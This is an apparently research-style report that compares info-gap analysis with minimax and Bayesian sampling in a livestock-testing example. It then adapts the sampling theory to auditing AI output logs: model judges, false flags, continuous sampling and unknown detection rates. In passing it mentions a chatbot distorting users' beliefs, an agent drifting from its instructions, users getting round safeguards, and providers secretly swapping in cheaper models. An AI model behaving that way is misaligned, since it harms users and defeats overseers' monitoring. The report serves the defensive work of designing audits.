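Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has criticised info-gap analysis in writing since 2006. Ben-Haim's book had described the method as "radically different" from all current theories of decision under uncertainty. Sniedovich responded in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), where he set out to prove that info-gap analysis is a special case of a rule Abraham Wald published in 1945.

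People who follow Wald's maximin rule, which is the minimax rule stated for gains instead of losses, assume that whatever they choose, the worst possible state of the world for that choice will occur. The rule is very cautious. In one of Sniedovich's examples, one envelope contains either 201 or 202 dollars, and another contains either 2 dollars or one of five amounts from about 100,000 to 500 million dollars. Someone who follows the rule takes the first envelope.

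The proof turns info-gap analysis into a game of this kind. For the herd, an official picks both a sample size and a value of h. Nature then picks any r from 0 to h. The official scores h if the expected loss stays within the limit and nothing if it does not. With ten tests and h = 0.001479, the official is certain to score 0.001479. With h = 0.0015, Nature can pick r = 0.0015, which breaks the 3 million limit, and the score is zero. The highest score an official can guarantee is exactly the robustness from info-gap analysis:

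max over m and h of [ min over r in [0, h] of h × I(m, r) ]

where I(m, r) is 1 if L(m|r) ≤ Lc and 0 otherwise. To get this result, Sniedovich had to make h part of the decision and replace the loss with a new score. The theorem of Troffaes and Gosling leaves the original decision and loss unchanged.

Ben-Haim (2010) agrees that anyone can describe an info-gap choice as a worst-case choice by supposing that the decision-maker believes the unknown quantity lies within a suitable range. But he argues that people cannot adjust their beliefs to suit the method, and that the two approaches can recommend different choices to someone whose beliefs are already fixed.

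In the herd example, the two methods lead to different sample sizes, although the difference matters little. Suppose officials think r could be as high as 0.001479 but can tolerate an expected loss of only 1 million. No sample size guarantees a loss that low. The minimax choice is still ten tests, which have the lowest worst-case loss. The info-gap choice is four, because four tests keep the expected loss within 1 million for r up to 0.000426, compared with 0.000407 for ten tests. Testing four animals instead of ten raises the worst-case loss from 3.00 million to 3.03 million (calculated here).

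Ben-Haim also argues that, under certain conditions, the most robust option is the one most likely to succeed, even when the probabilities are unknown. This holds for the herd as long as r is below about 4% (derived here). A sample then meets the 3 million limit exactly when r is no higher than the sample's robustness, so the most robust sample has the best chance of meeting the limit, whatever distribution r follows. That chance might still be very small, and using ten tests instead of one raises it only by the probability that r falls between 0.001435 and 0.001479.

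Sniedovich's more serious objection is that info-gap analysis tests options only near a guess. He proves that widening the range of possible values beyond what the chosen option covers does not change the result. For the herd, the answer would be ten tests whether r could be at most 1% or as high as 100%. If the uncertainty is severe, the estimate is likely to be badly wrong, and Sniedovich sees no reason why an option that is safe near a bad estimate should be safe near the true value. In *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), he writes that the method measures the size of the safe region around an estimate but not how wrong its users can be.

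He illustrates the problem with an investor who splits money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. An investor who estimates the assets' future values at 16 and 14 and follows info-gap analysis would put 60% into the first. With estimates of 20 and 20, the investor would split the money evenly, and the robustness of that choice would be almost twice as large. A severely uncertain investor has no good reason to prefer one pair of estimates to the other.

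Ben-Haim answers that an info-gap model has no fixed neighbourhood, because the ranges keep growing, usually without bound. In his 2012 article, he adds that small robustness justifies confidence only near the model, while large robustness justifies it over a wide domain. The analyst judges whether a given robustness counts as large.

For the herd, the recommendation does not depend on the initial estimate of r. If officials started from r = 0.001 instead of zero and let the range grow in both directions, the highest loss would still be at the upper end. Of the options, ten tests would still keep the loss within the 3 million limit up to the highest r (derived here). The estimate does not matter here because there is only one unknown and the loss rises with it. In the gecko study, the range for each of the 43 parameters is a percentage of its own estimate, so bad estimates can distort the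 result.

Sniedovich's objection that the analysis ignores everything outside the range does apply to the herd. Since r cannot exceed 1, we can calculate the worst case over all its values. Testing 36 animals gives the lowest worst-case expected loss, 7.2 million, which occurs when r is about 0.009. Testing ten gives a worst-case expected loss of 8.4 million, when r is about 0.013 (calculated here). At higher values of r, the loss falls because the infection is so widespread that the tests usually find it.

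Officials probably should not plan for this worst case. At r = 0.009, about 90% of herds would contain an infected animal (calculated here), which is hard to believe of animals that travel with health papers.

At 0.001479, the upper end of the range, nearly a third of herds are infected. That is already a pessimistic assumption for most diseases, even though the range covers only a tiny share of the interval from 0 to 1. Ben-Haim is right that somebody who knows the border has to judge whether the range is wide enough. It might be too narrow for a disease like bluetongue, whose risk changed completely within a few years.

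Sniedovich would reply that if the health papers are good evidence that r is close to zero, the uncertainty is not severe and a method for severe uncertainty is unnecessary. That seems fair for this example, since Troffaes and Gosling do assume that r is very small. Sniedovich and Ben-Haim have not settled the matter. Sniedovich (2022) raised the same issues again in a review of one of Ben-Haim's later chapters.

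### What officials have to supply instead of a probability

Officials can use info-gap analysis or search for undominated options without judging how likely each value of r is. They might welcome that, because such judgements can be hard to defend. To use the prior with a mean of 0.0002 in the Bayesian example, they would have to believe that r is probably below one in a million, and few people could defend such a specific belief about a new disease.

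But without a probability for the infection rate, something else has to determine the sample size. Raising the loss limit from 0.5 million to 3 million moves the info-gap choice from 2 tests to 10, and raising the prior mean from 0.0002 to 0.0016 moves the Bayesian choice by the same amount. Troffaes and Gosling are not surprised that the methods agree, because they chose inputs that express a similar degree of uncertainty. An official who cannot justify a prior mean may find it just as hard to justify a loss limit of 3 million.

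Officials who keep the undominated options have to state a range for r. If they say that r lies between 0 and 0.001479, they give every higher value a probability of zero, which is also a judgement about probability, though much less detailed than a full prior.

Info-gap analysis produces the range, so officials do not have to choose it beforehand. But once they learn that ten tests are good enough when r is at most 0.001479, they have to decide whether r is likely to be below that. Philosophers have raised a similar concern about Robust Decision Making, a related method from the RAND Corporation. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) note in *Tough enough?* that a measure of robustness seems to bring back the kind of probability that was supposed to be unavailable, though they suggest that this concern may have an answer.

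The loss limit also implies a probability. In this model, with ten tests, a herd costs 81,000 if it passes and is healthy, 181,000 if officials destroy it, and about 10.1 million if it causes an outbreak. None of these outcomes costs 3 million. An expected loss of that size means that the chance of an outbreak is about 29% (calculated here). Officials might accept "3 million" but be alarmed by "29%", so it would be better to state the limit as a probability from the start.

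If the tolerated chance of an outbreak is 5% per herd, the corresponding loss limit is about 0.5 million, and info-gap analysis recommends only two tests. The stricter limit leads to less testing because an affordable sample can meet it only when infection is very rare, and extra tests are then hardly worth their cost. Those two tests keep the chance of an outbreak within 5% only if fewer than about 1 animal in 4,800 is infected.

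## What changes when the animals are AI outputs

An AI auditor can reuse most of the herd model's treatment of sampling, but has to replace its costs and its rule for destroying the herd. The table gives this report's own comparison of Troffaes and Gosling's model with an audit of AI logs.

| Herd model | AI audit | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | One output, a whole conversation or an agent's run | Needs changing: the auditor has to choose the unit |
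| Herd of 250 | Batch of logs, perhaps a million conversations | Carries over |
| Independent infections | Harms that cluster by user, topic or model version | Needs changing |
| Random sample of m animals | Random sample of m outputs | Carries over |
| Test with a known detection rate | Human reader or model judge | The formula carries over, but p is usually unknown |
| Specificity of 0.999 | The same value, over thousands of outputs | Needs changing: somebody has to confirm flags |
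| Destroying the herd after one positive | Patching, restricting or withdrawing the model | Fails as an automatic rule |
| Testing cost of 1,000(m − 1)² | Roughly constant cost per output | Fails |
| Outbreak after the herd enters | Harm to users and other people | Needs changing: harms add up, and some have already happened |
| One decision about one herd | Logs that keep arriving | Needs changing |

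### Batches, harms and remedies

As in veterinary surveys, the required sample hardly grows with the size of the batch, but the number of harms that can be missed by an audit that finds none grows in proportion to the batch. At an infestation rate of 0.5%, a lot of 10,000 units contains 50 infested ones and a lot of 200,000 contains 1,000. The North American Plant Protection Organization's manual *Risk Based Sampling* suggests sampling a fixed proportion of lots above about 30,000 units or inspecting them more strictly. By the same reasoning, an AI company whose traffic doubles would have to halve its target rate to keep the number of harmful outputs it might miss from rising.

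In a log of a million conversations, at least one harmful output is often almost certain, so the auditor is more interested in how many there are. The herd model fits this case poorly because it assumes the outbreak cost is the same for one infected animal as for fifty. Fifty dangerous medical answers from a chatbot probably do about fifty times as much damage as one. That assumption suits only harms where a single case could be a disaster, such as working instructions for a biological weapon.

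Border officials test the herd before it enters the country. Auditors who sample from a log are checking outputs that users have already received, so finding a harmful one can only prevent later harm. Testing a model before release is closer to a border inspection, but testers have to guess what users will ask.

The nearest equivalent to destroying the herd is withdrawing the model. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a monitoring system that automatically suspends a model if its scores from a judge fall below a set threshold. The suspension lasts until someone has re-evaluated the model, so a suspended model, unlike a slaughtered herd, can come back. Developers can also add a filter, retrain the model or block one type of request. These options all cost less than a withdrawal but may leave some of the harm in place.

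The assumption that infections are independent is harder to apply to AI outputs. An auditor who reads several conversations from each user has to correct for clustering, and one batch is unlikely to be enough to estimate how strong the clustering is. NAPPO simulated consignments with an average infestation rate of 0.5%, taking 30 units from each of 20 crates. With one consignment, the standard error of the clustering estimate was about as large as the estimate itself. It took 30 to 40 consignments to reduce the error to about a third of the estimate. An auditor who samples conversations individually doesn't need to estimate clustering.

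### Costs that grow with the sample

Each additional output costs about as much to read as the first, and the cost of confirming flags also grows in proportion to the sample. Suppose, using invented prices, that a model judge costs 1 cent per output and a person's time to check a flag costs $5. At a specificity of 0.999, checking false flags adds half a cent per inspected output. At 0.99, it adds 5 cents, which is five times the cost of the judge.

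To adapt the loss formula, suppose an auditor inspects m outputs from a very large log, and developers fix the model if anyone confirms a harmful one. The expected loss is then (derived here):

L = k × m + t × [1 − (1 − pr)^m] + a × r × N × (1 − pr)^m

Here k is the cost of inspecting one output, t the cost of the fix, a the cost of one harmful output, and N the number of outputs the model will produce before the next audit. The term (1 − pr)^m is the probability that the audit finds nothing. For simplicity, the formula assumes that the fix removes the harm completely.

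Fixing the model is worthwhile only if the fix costs less than the harm it prevents, so the harm rate r must be above t/(aN). If a fix costs t = 100,000, a harmful output costs a = 1,000 and the model will produce N = 1,000,000 outputs, the break-even harm rate is 1 in 10,000. An auditor could use this as the target rate, which the veterinary sample-size formulas take as given.

The next table uses these costs, an inspection cost of 1 per output and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 (all calculated here).

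| Detection rate | Best sample | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8,200 | 109,000 |
| 0.4 | 14,700 | 117,000 |
| 0.01 | 219,700 | 420,000 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

In the herd example, a worse test made the best sample smaller, but here a worse judge makes it larger, because reading more outputs is a cheap way to make up for misses. This holds until the detection rate is so low that reading another output costs more than it is expected to save. At a detection rate of 0.001, the best choice is not to audit.

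The sample sizes are only an illustration, because an auditor who already knew that the harm rate was 1 in 1,000 would tell the developers to fix the model without an audit. The sample sizes also rest on the assumption that the audit is equally likely to recognise every harmful output. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of harm, reading more outputs will not detect it.

### Choosing the unit of inspection

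In a herd, the unit tested is the animal, but an AI log can be divided into different units, such as steps or runs. Suppose an AI agent takes 50 steps in each run and each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. About 1 run in 200 then contains a harmful step (calculated here). Both rates describe the same log, so a harm rate means little unless the auditor states the unit.

Published rates also depend on the unit counted. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but that 0.03% of messages did. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. These figures measure distress among users rather than harmful answers, but an audit of the answers would also have to choose between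 counting users and counting messages.

Some harms are visible only across several messages, so an auditor who reads messages individually has a detection rate close to zero for them, even when reading carefully. For example, a question about medication doses can be routine alone but alarming after an earlier message about suicide. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that emerge over a long conversation or only across separate ones. The company now has a model write short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern.

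Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used the whole conversation as the unit, and had language models examine 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In most of the groups of conversations where Claude could distort beliefs, the problem grew worse as the conversation went on, so an audit of single messages would probably have underestimated it. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to one transcript at a time, so they could not follow a user across conversations.

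Larger units take longer to read, a single harmful sentence is easier to miss in a transcript of 100 messages, and joining up a user's conversations requires access to more personal data. A reasonable choice is the smallest unit that contains the whole harm, which can mean separate audits for different harms. For example, an auditor can find a leaked password in a single output but may need the full run to see that an agent has slowly drifted from its instructions.

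### False flags and their confirmation

With a specificity of 0.999, ten tests on a healthy herd produce a false positive about 1% of the time (calculated here). A government can live with that, even if it destroys the herd each time. But if an auditor inspects 10,000 harmless outputs with the same specificity, the chance that none of them raises a flag is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

An AI company that withdrew its model after any flag would almost certainly withdraw even a harmless model. For a 95% chance of no false flags, the audit could wrongly flag at most about one in 195,000 harmless outputs (calculated here).

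The number of false flags matters most when harms are rare. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 contains one harmful output on average, and the audit raises about ten false flags. Even if the audit catches every harm, about ten of every eleven flags are wrong. If it catches only half, there are about 20 false flags for each true one. OpenAI makes the same point about a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false positives because a system with a stricter standard for flagging would miss too many unsafe conversations.

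This affects how to read reports of very low harm rates. Sharma and colleagues classed 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. A classifier with a specificity of 0.999 would label 0.1% of harmless conversations as severe, which is more than the total they found, so their classifier must have been more specific than that. But even at a specificity of 0.9995, about two-thirds of the severe labels would be wrong (calculated here).

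The researchers checked their classifier against human ratings, and more than 95% of its labels were within one severity level of the human rating. That is good agreement, but it does not show how many of the severe labels were correct, because a moderate case labelled severe also counts as within one level.

*CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents. The paper keeps separate denominators for different kinds of inspection, partly so that no one reports the results of a screen as a confirmed rate of bad sessions.

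Instead of confirming each flag, an auditor could set a cut-point for the total number of flags, as veterinarians do with FreeCalc. If 10,000 harmless outputs raise ten false flags on average, the total will be 15 or lower about 95% of the time, so the auditor could treat 16 or more as evidence of harm. To have a 95% chance of reaching 16, the audit would need about 13 true flags in addition to the false ones. Even with perfect detection, that requires a harm rate of about 13 in 10,000. If people confirmed each flag without error, the same sample would detect a rate of 3 in 10,000 (calculated here). The auditor must also know the specificity accurately. If it were 0.998 instead of 0.999, 10,000 harmless outputs would raise about 20 flags on average and usually reach the cut-point.

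Confirming flags is therefore better when people have time for it, and they usually do, because ten or twenty flags do not take long to read. But confirmation, like repeat testing of animals, wrongly rejects some true cases. If it lowers the detection rate from 90% to 81%, detecting a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 37,000 outputs instead of 33,000 (calculated here).

A low-compute initial screen loses cases in the same way. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, before a larger model classified the rest. They found that the screen also discarded a little over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe problems.

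There also isn't always a correct answer for the person who confirms a flag. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge ChatGPT's responses in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. Many of these cases were deliberately difficult, and people would presumably agree more often about ordinary outputs, but flagged outputs tend to be difficult too. An auditor could count disputed flags as harmful, or report the harm rate both with and without them. Dropping them without saying so would make the audit's results look more clear-cut than they were.

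### Logs that arrive as a stream

A border official makes one decision about each herd, while an AI system produces new outputs continuously. Manufacturers had a similar problem with goods on a conveyor belt, and in 1943 H. F. Dodge proposed a continuous sampling plan for them, now called CSP-1. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from Bell Labs, describes the plan. The inspector starts by checking every unit. After a set number of consecutive units without a defect, called the clearing number, the inspector checks only a randomly chosen fraction of the units that follow. As soon as one of these is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every unit.

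Border agencies apply such plans to importers, with each consignment as a unit. According to NAPPO, importers in Australia with a good record qualify for inspection of 10 to 50% of their consignments and return to 100% after a failure. Mexico uses a more forgiving version called CSP-3. After a first defect, inspectors check the next four units and resume full inspection immediately only if they find another defect among them. An analysis of low-risk importers in Mexico in 2013 estimated the saving in inspection costs at about 50%.

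After a new version comes out, a model judge could read every output and move to a sample once enough outputs had passed. CSP-1 can keep harmful outputs from users only if the system holds each output until its inspection is over. Holding outputs is feasible when an agent is about to delete files, but it would slow down an ordinary chat. If auditors apply CSP-1 to past logs, it only sets how much they read.

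Dodge's plan guarantees a limit on the long-run share of defective units that get through, provided that inspectors recognise every defective unit they inspect and replace it with a good one. With a clearing number of 100 and a sampling fraction of 10%, that share never exceeds about 1.1% (calculated here), whatever the defect rate on the line, as long as the rate is constant. A higher defect rate keeps inspectors in full inspection for longer, so they catch a larger share of the defective units.

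This protection depends on the inspector noticing the defects. In *Analytical distributions and statistics for managing import pathway risk* (2022), Barnes, Hood and Giannini extended Dodge's theory to inspections that can miss contamination. They found that design principles based on perfect detection do not necessarily reduce risk when detection is imperfect.

The reason can be seen from the average share of units that the inspector checks. If misses are independent and there are no false alarms, it is

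F = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − pr)^i]

where f is the sampling fraction and i the clearing number. The share of harmful units that gets through is r(1 − pF). The table uses i = 100 and f = 10% (all calculated here).

| Harm rate | Detection rate | Share inspected | Harmful share that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 23% | 0.77% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 16% | 0.92% |
| 4% | 1 | 87% | 0.53% |
| 4% | 0.5 | 46% | 3.1% |

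When an inspection misses a harmful unit, the unit gets through, and the clean record it leaves helps the stream qualify for lighter inspection. At a harm rate of 1%, halving the detection rate cuts the share of harms caught by two-thirds, from 23% to 8%. At a harm rate of 4%, the share that gets through is almost three times the limit guaranteed under Dodge's theory.

Australia still uses a continuous sampling plan at its border. The government research bureau ABARES has since published *An analytical framework for the design and analysis of continuous sampling plans*, which gives modelling methods for designing and monitoring such plans. The methods also allow comparisons of the risks and costs of schemes in different countries.

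Dodge's limit also assumes a stable defect rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a different one. In the worst case, every unit is good during full inspection and defective during sampling. With the settings above, defective units that get through would then make up about 8% of all units (calculated here). AI traffic is unlikely to follow this pattern, but it does shift when developers update a model or users discover a new way around its safeguards. Returning to full inspection after every update would deal with the changes the auditor knows about.

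When 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, a run of 100 harmless outputs is almost guaranteed, so CSP-1 with a clearing number of 100 would spend nearly all its time sampling. With a clearing number of 30,000, even a perfect inspector would read about 69% of all outputs. If false flags counted as defects and specificity were 0.999, the auditor would practically never see 30,000 outputs in a row without a flag (calculated here). CSP-1 can therefore work for rare AI harms only if full inspection takes few resources and somebody confirms each flag before it resets the count.

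### An AI audit that fits the model

Companies often pay to use a large language model on a provider's computers. The provider could save money by secretly running a smaller model, or by running the promised one with less precise arithmetic. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit to detect this. The audit checks whether the provider runs the promised model, not whether the answers are harmful, but it closely matches the sampling part of the herd model.

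The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the promised model, so it can't later swap in another model undetected. With each answer, it sends a fingerprint of the scores that the model computed when choosing each word. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, and only after receiving an answer asks the provider to prove how it was produced. The provider then runs a full-precision version of the promised model on the same words and proves how far the new scores differ from the fingerprinted ones. Rounding causes small differences even in honest runs, so the auditor flags a request only if too many of the differences are large.

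Guo and colleagues measured the detection rate by deliberately making the kinds of changes the audit was meant to catch, much as Norway's laboratory adds tapeworm eggs to samples. When they replaced a model with a smaller one, the audit detected between 42% and 99% of the requests, depending on the model and the type of question. When they used less precise arithmetic, it detected only between 1.3% and 10.3%.

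A detection rate of 1.3% would be hopeless for a border official with one herd. But a provider that cheats on every request gives the auditor a new chance each time, and the probability of catching it at least once reaches 95% within about 230 checks:

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.013) ≈ 229

Guo and colleagues calculate that the number of requests to audit rises to about 3,000 if a provider cheats on only 10% of requests and the audit detects 1% of those. This number does not depend on how many requests the provider serves. Each proof takes hundreds of times as long as producing the answer, but the proofs add little computation for a provider that handles billions of requests a day.

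False flags are rare enough that nobody has to confirm each flag. None of the honest requests in the experiments raised a flag, but there were only a few thousand, so the researchers extrapolated from the most extreme honest results and estimated a false-flag rate below 1 in 100,000. They also act only if at least four of 3,000 daily checks raise a flag. At the estimated rate, this cut-point would wrongly accuse an honest provider on fewer than one day in ten million.

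The cut-point makes cheating harder to prove. If a provider cheated on every request, at the 1.3% detection rate, it would take about 600 checks to have a 95% chance of raising four flags. A provider that cheated on 10% of requests, with 1% of those detected, would fail on about 35% of days, but its chance of passing every day of a 30-day month would be only about two in a million (calculated here).

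This audit has two advantages that an audit for harmful outputs usually lacks. First, anyone with the promised model can calculate the correct scores and compare them with the reported ones. Second, a provider has to cheat often to save a worthwhile amount of money, and Guo and colleagues assume it cheats on at least 10% of requests. Harmful outputs have no such minimum rate and can be as rare as one in a million.

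Even here, the detection rate was lower on new data. The researchers chose thresholds that would detect at least 5% of low-precision requests in a setup sample. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the audit detected only 1.3%, 2.0% and 3.6% of low-precision requests on other questions from the same three collections. An auditor who relied on the 5% rate would stop after 59 checks, expecting a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheated every time. At the 1.3% rate, the chance would be 54% (calculated here).

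## What a clean audit shows when its detection rate is unknown

Unlike the researchers who tested the audit of model providers, an auditor looking for harmful outputs often cannot measure the detection rate. Suppose that somebody confirms every flag without error, so that false alarms play no part. An inspected output then counts as a finding only if it is harmful, which has probability r, and the audit recognises it, which has probability p. Each random draw produces a finding with probability pr, and the probability that m independent draws produce none is

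Pr(clean audit) = (1 − pr)^m

The harm rate and the detection rate appear in this formula only as a product. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful and the audit detects every harm, an audit of 3,000 conversations has a 74% chance of finding none. The chance is also 74% if 1 in 1,000 is harmful and the audit detects a tenth of the harms, or if 1 in 10 is harmful and the audit detects one harm in a thousand (calculated here). In a month of a million conversations, the first case means 100 harmful conversations and the last means 100,000. A clean audit is equally likely in all three cases, so it isn't evidence for any one over the others.

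The auditor cannot distinguish the three cases by taking a larger sample. With 30,000 conversations, the chance of a clean audit drops to 5% in all of them. The auditor can learn from a clean audit that pr is small, but not whether harm is rare or the audit is poor.

The problem remains when the audit does find harm. If it confirms 5 harmful outputs among 10,000, the best estimate of pr is 1 in 2,000. The harm rate r is then about 1 in 2,000 if the audit catches every harmful output and about 1 in 200 if it catches a tenth of them. However, the detection rate p cannot be greater than 1, so r cannot be smaller than pr. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the harm rate is above about 1 in 5,100, whatever p is (calculated here). People usually want an upper limit from a clean audit, and that requires some information about p.

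Ecologists face a related problem when they search repeatedly for a pest and never find it. Ben-Haim (2011), in *Interpreting Null Results from Measurements with Uncertain Correlations*, considers searches whose results may influence one another. A searcher who knows that nobody has found the pest so far may become bored or overconfident and search less carefully, or may decide that they had better find one and search harder. Ben-Haim points out that when every search finds nothing, the results are not enough to estimate both how likely a search is to find nothing and how strongly the searches are correlated.

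Boredom would also lower the detection rate as an audit goes on. For rare harms, the chance of a clean audit depends on the average detection rate over the whole sample. If reviewers recognise 90% of harmful outputs in the first 1,000 conversations but 30% in the next 2,000, the average is 50%, and the 3,000 conversations provide as much evidence as 1,500 read perfectly (calculated here).

### A bound that needs a floor

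As in the rule of three, setting (1 − pr)^m to 0.05 gives pr ≈ 3/m, so the 95% bound on the harm rate is

r < 3/(mp)

The auditor can use this bound without knowing p exactly, as long as they know that p is at least some floor f. The bound is then r < 3/(mf), and if p is higher than f, the true bound is tighter. The table shows the bounds for different floors, all calculated for this report.

| Floor on the detection rate | Bound from 3,000 clean outputs | Sample for a target rate of 1 in 10,000 |
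|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 500 | 60,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 200 | 150,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 3,000,000 |
| No floor | No bound | No sample is large enough |

The last row follows from the formula. For any sample size, there is a detection rate p so low that a clean audit cannot rule out any harm rate, even 100%. If p were 0.001, an audit of 3,000 conversations would find nothing 5% of the time even if every conversation were harmful. The same would be true of an audit of a million conversations if p were 3 in a million.

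The floor on the detection rate has to hold for harmful outputs in real traffic, including any kinds the audit tends to miss. An auditor might, for example, obtain this floor by planting known harmful outputs among those to be inspected, but would then have to argue that the planted outputs are no easier to recognise than real ones.

If the floor comes from an experiment, it has its own margin of error. The final bound can then be wrong because the floor is too high or because the audit came back clean by chance. With 95% confidence in each part, the combined confidence could be as low as 90%. Requiring 97.5% for each part gives at least 95% overall and raises the 3 in the formula to about 3.7 (derived here).

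An auditor without a floor for the detection rate could instead assign probabilities to its possible values. This gives a bound, but the bound depends heavily on how much probability goes to low detection rates. If the auditor considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely, the average chance of a clean audit falls to 5% only when the harm rate reaches about 20/m. For 3,000 outputs, that is 1 in 150, nearly seven times the bound for a perfect audit. For 99% confidence, the bound is 100/m, compared with 4.6/m for a perfect audit (derived here).

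If the auditor could restrict p to values between 0.6 and 1, still all equally likely, the 95% bound would be 3.9/m, close to the 3.7/m from fixing p at the average of 0.8 (calculated here). Uncertainty about whether a good judge detects 70% or 90% of harms therefore has fairly little effect on the bound, but a modest chance that it detects hardly any has a large effect, and people are likely to have the least evidence about that chance.

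### How wrong can a guess of 0.8 be?

Suppose the auditor's best guess for the detection rate, p, is 0.8, and the auditor wants at least a 95% chance of finding a harmful output if harms occur at the target rate of 1 in 10,000. An info-gap analysis can then treat p as unknown and consider wider and wider ranges around 0.8. Only the lower end of each range matters, because a higher detection rate never makes the audit less likely to find a harmful output.

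For a sample of m outputs, the lowest detection rate p that still meets the requirement is 3/(m × target rate). The robustness is how far p can fall from 0.8 before it reaches that minimum (calculated for this report).

| Outputs inspected | Chance of a finding if p = 0.8 | Lowest p that meets the requirement | Tolerated fall from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 91% | 0.999 | Fails at the guess |
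| 37,500 | 95% | 0.80 | None |
| 50,000 | 98% | 0.60 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 99.97% | 0.30 | 63% |
| 200,000 | Above 99.99% | 0.15 | 81% |

An auditor who took the guess of 0.8 at face value would inspect 37,500 outputs and stop, but that sample fails the requirement if the detection rate is noticeably lower. The sample of 30,000 from the rule of three fails even if the guess is right. The main reason to increase the sample from 50,000 to 100,000 is that the audit would still be good enough if the judge missed 70% of the harms, as the third column shows. The increase raises the chance of a finding, shown in the second column, by less than two percentage points.

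Fox, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2007) proposed choosing sample sizes in this way in *An info-gap approach to power and sample size calculations*. They wrote for ecologists who have to guess both the size of an environmental effect and the natural variation around it before collecting any data. If the two guesses are equal, 10 samples give the customary 80% chance of detecting the effect as long as neither guess is wrong by more than 12%. With 50 samples, both guesses can be wrong by up to 48%. The method measures how much protection extra samples give against wrong guesses, but as Fox and colleagues acknowledge, somebody still has to supply the initial guess.

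Critics of info-gap analysis object to this dependence on a guess. *Info-Gap Decision Theory Campaign*, a web page by Sniedovich, quotes an assessment by Hayes and colleagues (2013) of how ecologists have used the method. Hayes and colleagues had four concerns: the results are sensitive to the initial estimate, the analysis stays near that estimate, the way of measuring errors is arbitrary, and the method uses judgements of plausibility without a proper basis.

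As in the herd example, the first two concerns matter little when there is only one unknown. Inspecting 100,000 outputs meets the requirement as long as p is at least 0.30, whether the guess was 0.8 or 0.6. The third concern affects the last column of the table, because a fall to 0.30 is 63% from a guess of 0.8 but 50% from a guess of 0.6, so it is better to report the lowest acceptable p than a percentage. The fourth concern remains, because the analysis cannot show whether a detection rate below 0.30 is plausible. It may well be for a kind of harm that the judge has never encountered.

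An info-gap analysis could also mislead an auditor through its starting estimate, as Ben-Haim's own analysis of null results shows. After six searches that find nothing, he starts from an estimate of 0.9915 for the probability that a search finds nothing, the value at which six such results in a row would happen 95% of the time. The rule of three instead uses the value at which they would happen 5% of the time, which is only 0.61 (calculated here), so his starting point is much more optimistic than a conventional bound.

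Ben-Haim then finds that uncertainty about correlation can favour an even more optimistic estimate. If an error of 0.0044 is acceptable, an estimate of 0.9955 tolerates twice as much uncertainty as 0.9915. He admits that this seems counter-intuitive, but it happens because his requirement treats an estimate that is too high as no worse than one that is too low. An auditor who is mainly worried about underestimating harm should require only that the estimate is not too optimistic. Under that requirement, the more optimistic estimate is never the more robust one (derived here).

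### Surveillance on Barrow Island

On Barrow Island, a nature reserve that also has a natural gas plant, ecologists have had to plan surveillance using detection rates that came largely from expert judgement. One condition of the plant's approval was a surveillance programme with at least an 80% chance of detecting any non-native species the project introduced.

*Robustness of surveillance for biosecurity with detection uncertainty* (Davidovitch, Stoklosa and colleagues, 2009) models surveillance for an invasive ant, *Pheidole megacephala*, when the detection rate is uncertain. The model includes both planned sampling and chance sightings by untrained workers. In an AI audit, the nearest equivalent to these sightings might be user complaints. The paper's info-gap analysis showed that the higher the required probability of detection, the less error a strategy could tolerate.

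In *Cost-effective surveillance of invasive species using info-gap theory*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated the cost of surveillance for the Asian house gecko with 40 uncertain parameters. The programme had to have an 80% chance of detecting at least one gecko if there were eight on the island. Based on the experts' estimates, this would cost only AU$11,143, but that budget left no margin for error in the estimates. With AU$40,000, the programme could still meet the requirement if the estimates were wrong by up to 37.5%.

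The budget had to be more than three times the estimated cost because errors in the estimates multiply. In the formula that Liu and colleagues use, the amount of surveillance needed depends mainly on the product of three uncertain numbers: how many geckos there are, what share of the area one trap or search covers, and how likely it is to detect a gecko there. If all three are 37.5% lower than estimated, their product is 24% of its estimated value, so the programme needs about four times as much surveillance (calculated here).

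The detection rates of the stages in an AI audit multiply in the same way. In the earlier example, a classifier, a model judge and a human reader together detected 65% of harmful outputs. If each stage's detection rate were 25% below its estimate in relative terms, the combined rate would be 27% (calculated here). An auditor who allows for error in the overall detection rate should therefore consider how errors in the separate stages combine.

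Liu and colleagues could also make their programme more robust by designing it to detect a population of 20 geckos instead of eight. It then tolerated errors of up to 50%, at a cost of AU$38,572. They warn against raising the number further, because the geckos could become established before anyone found them. An AI auditor can likewise make an audit more robust by accepting a higher target rate, but then more harm can go unnoticed.

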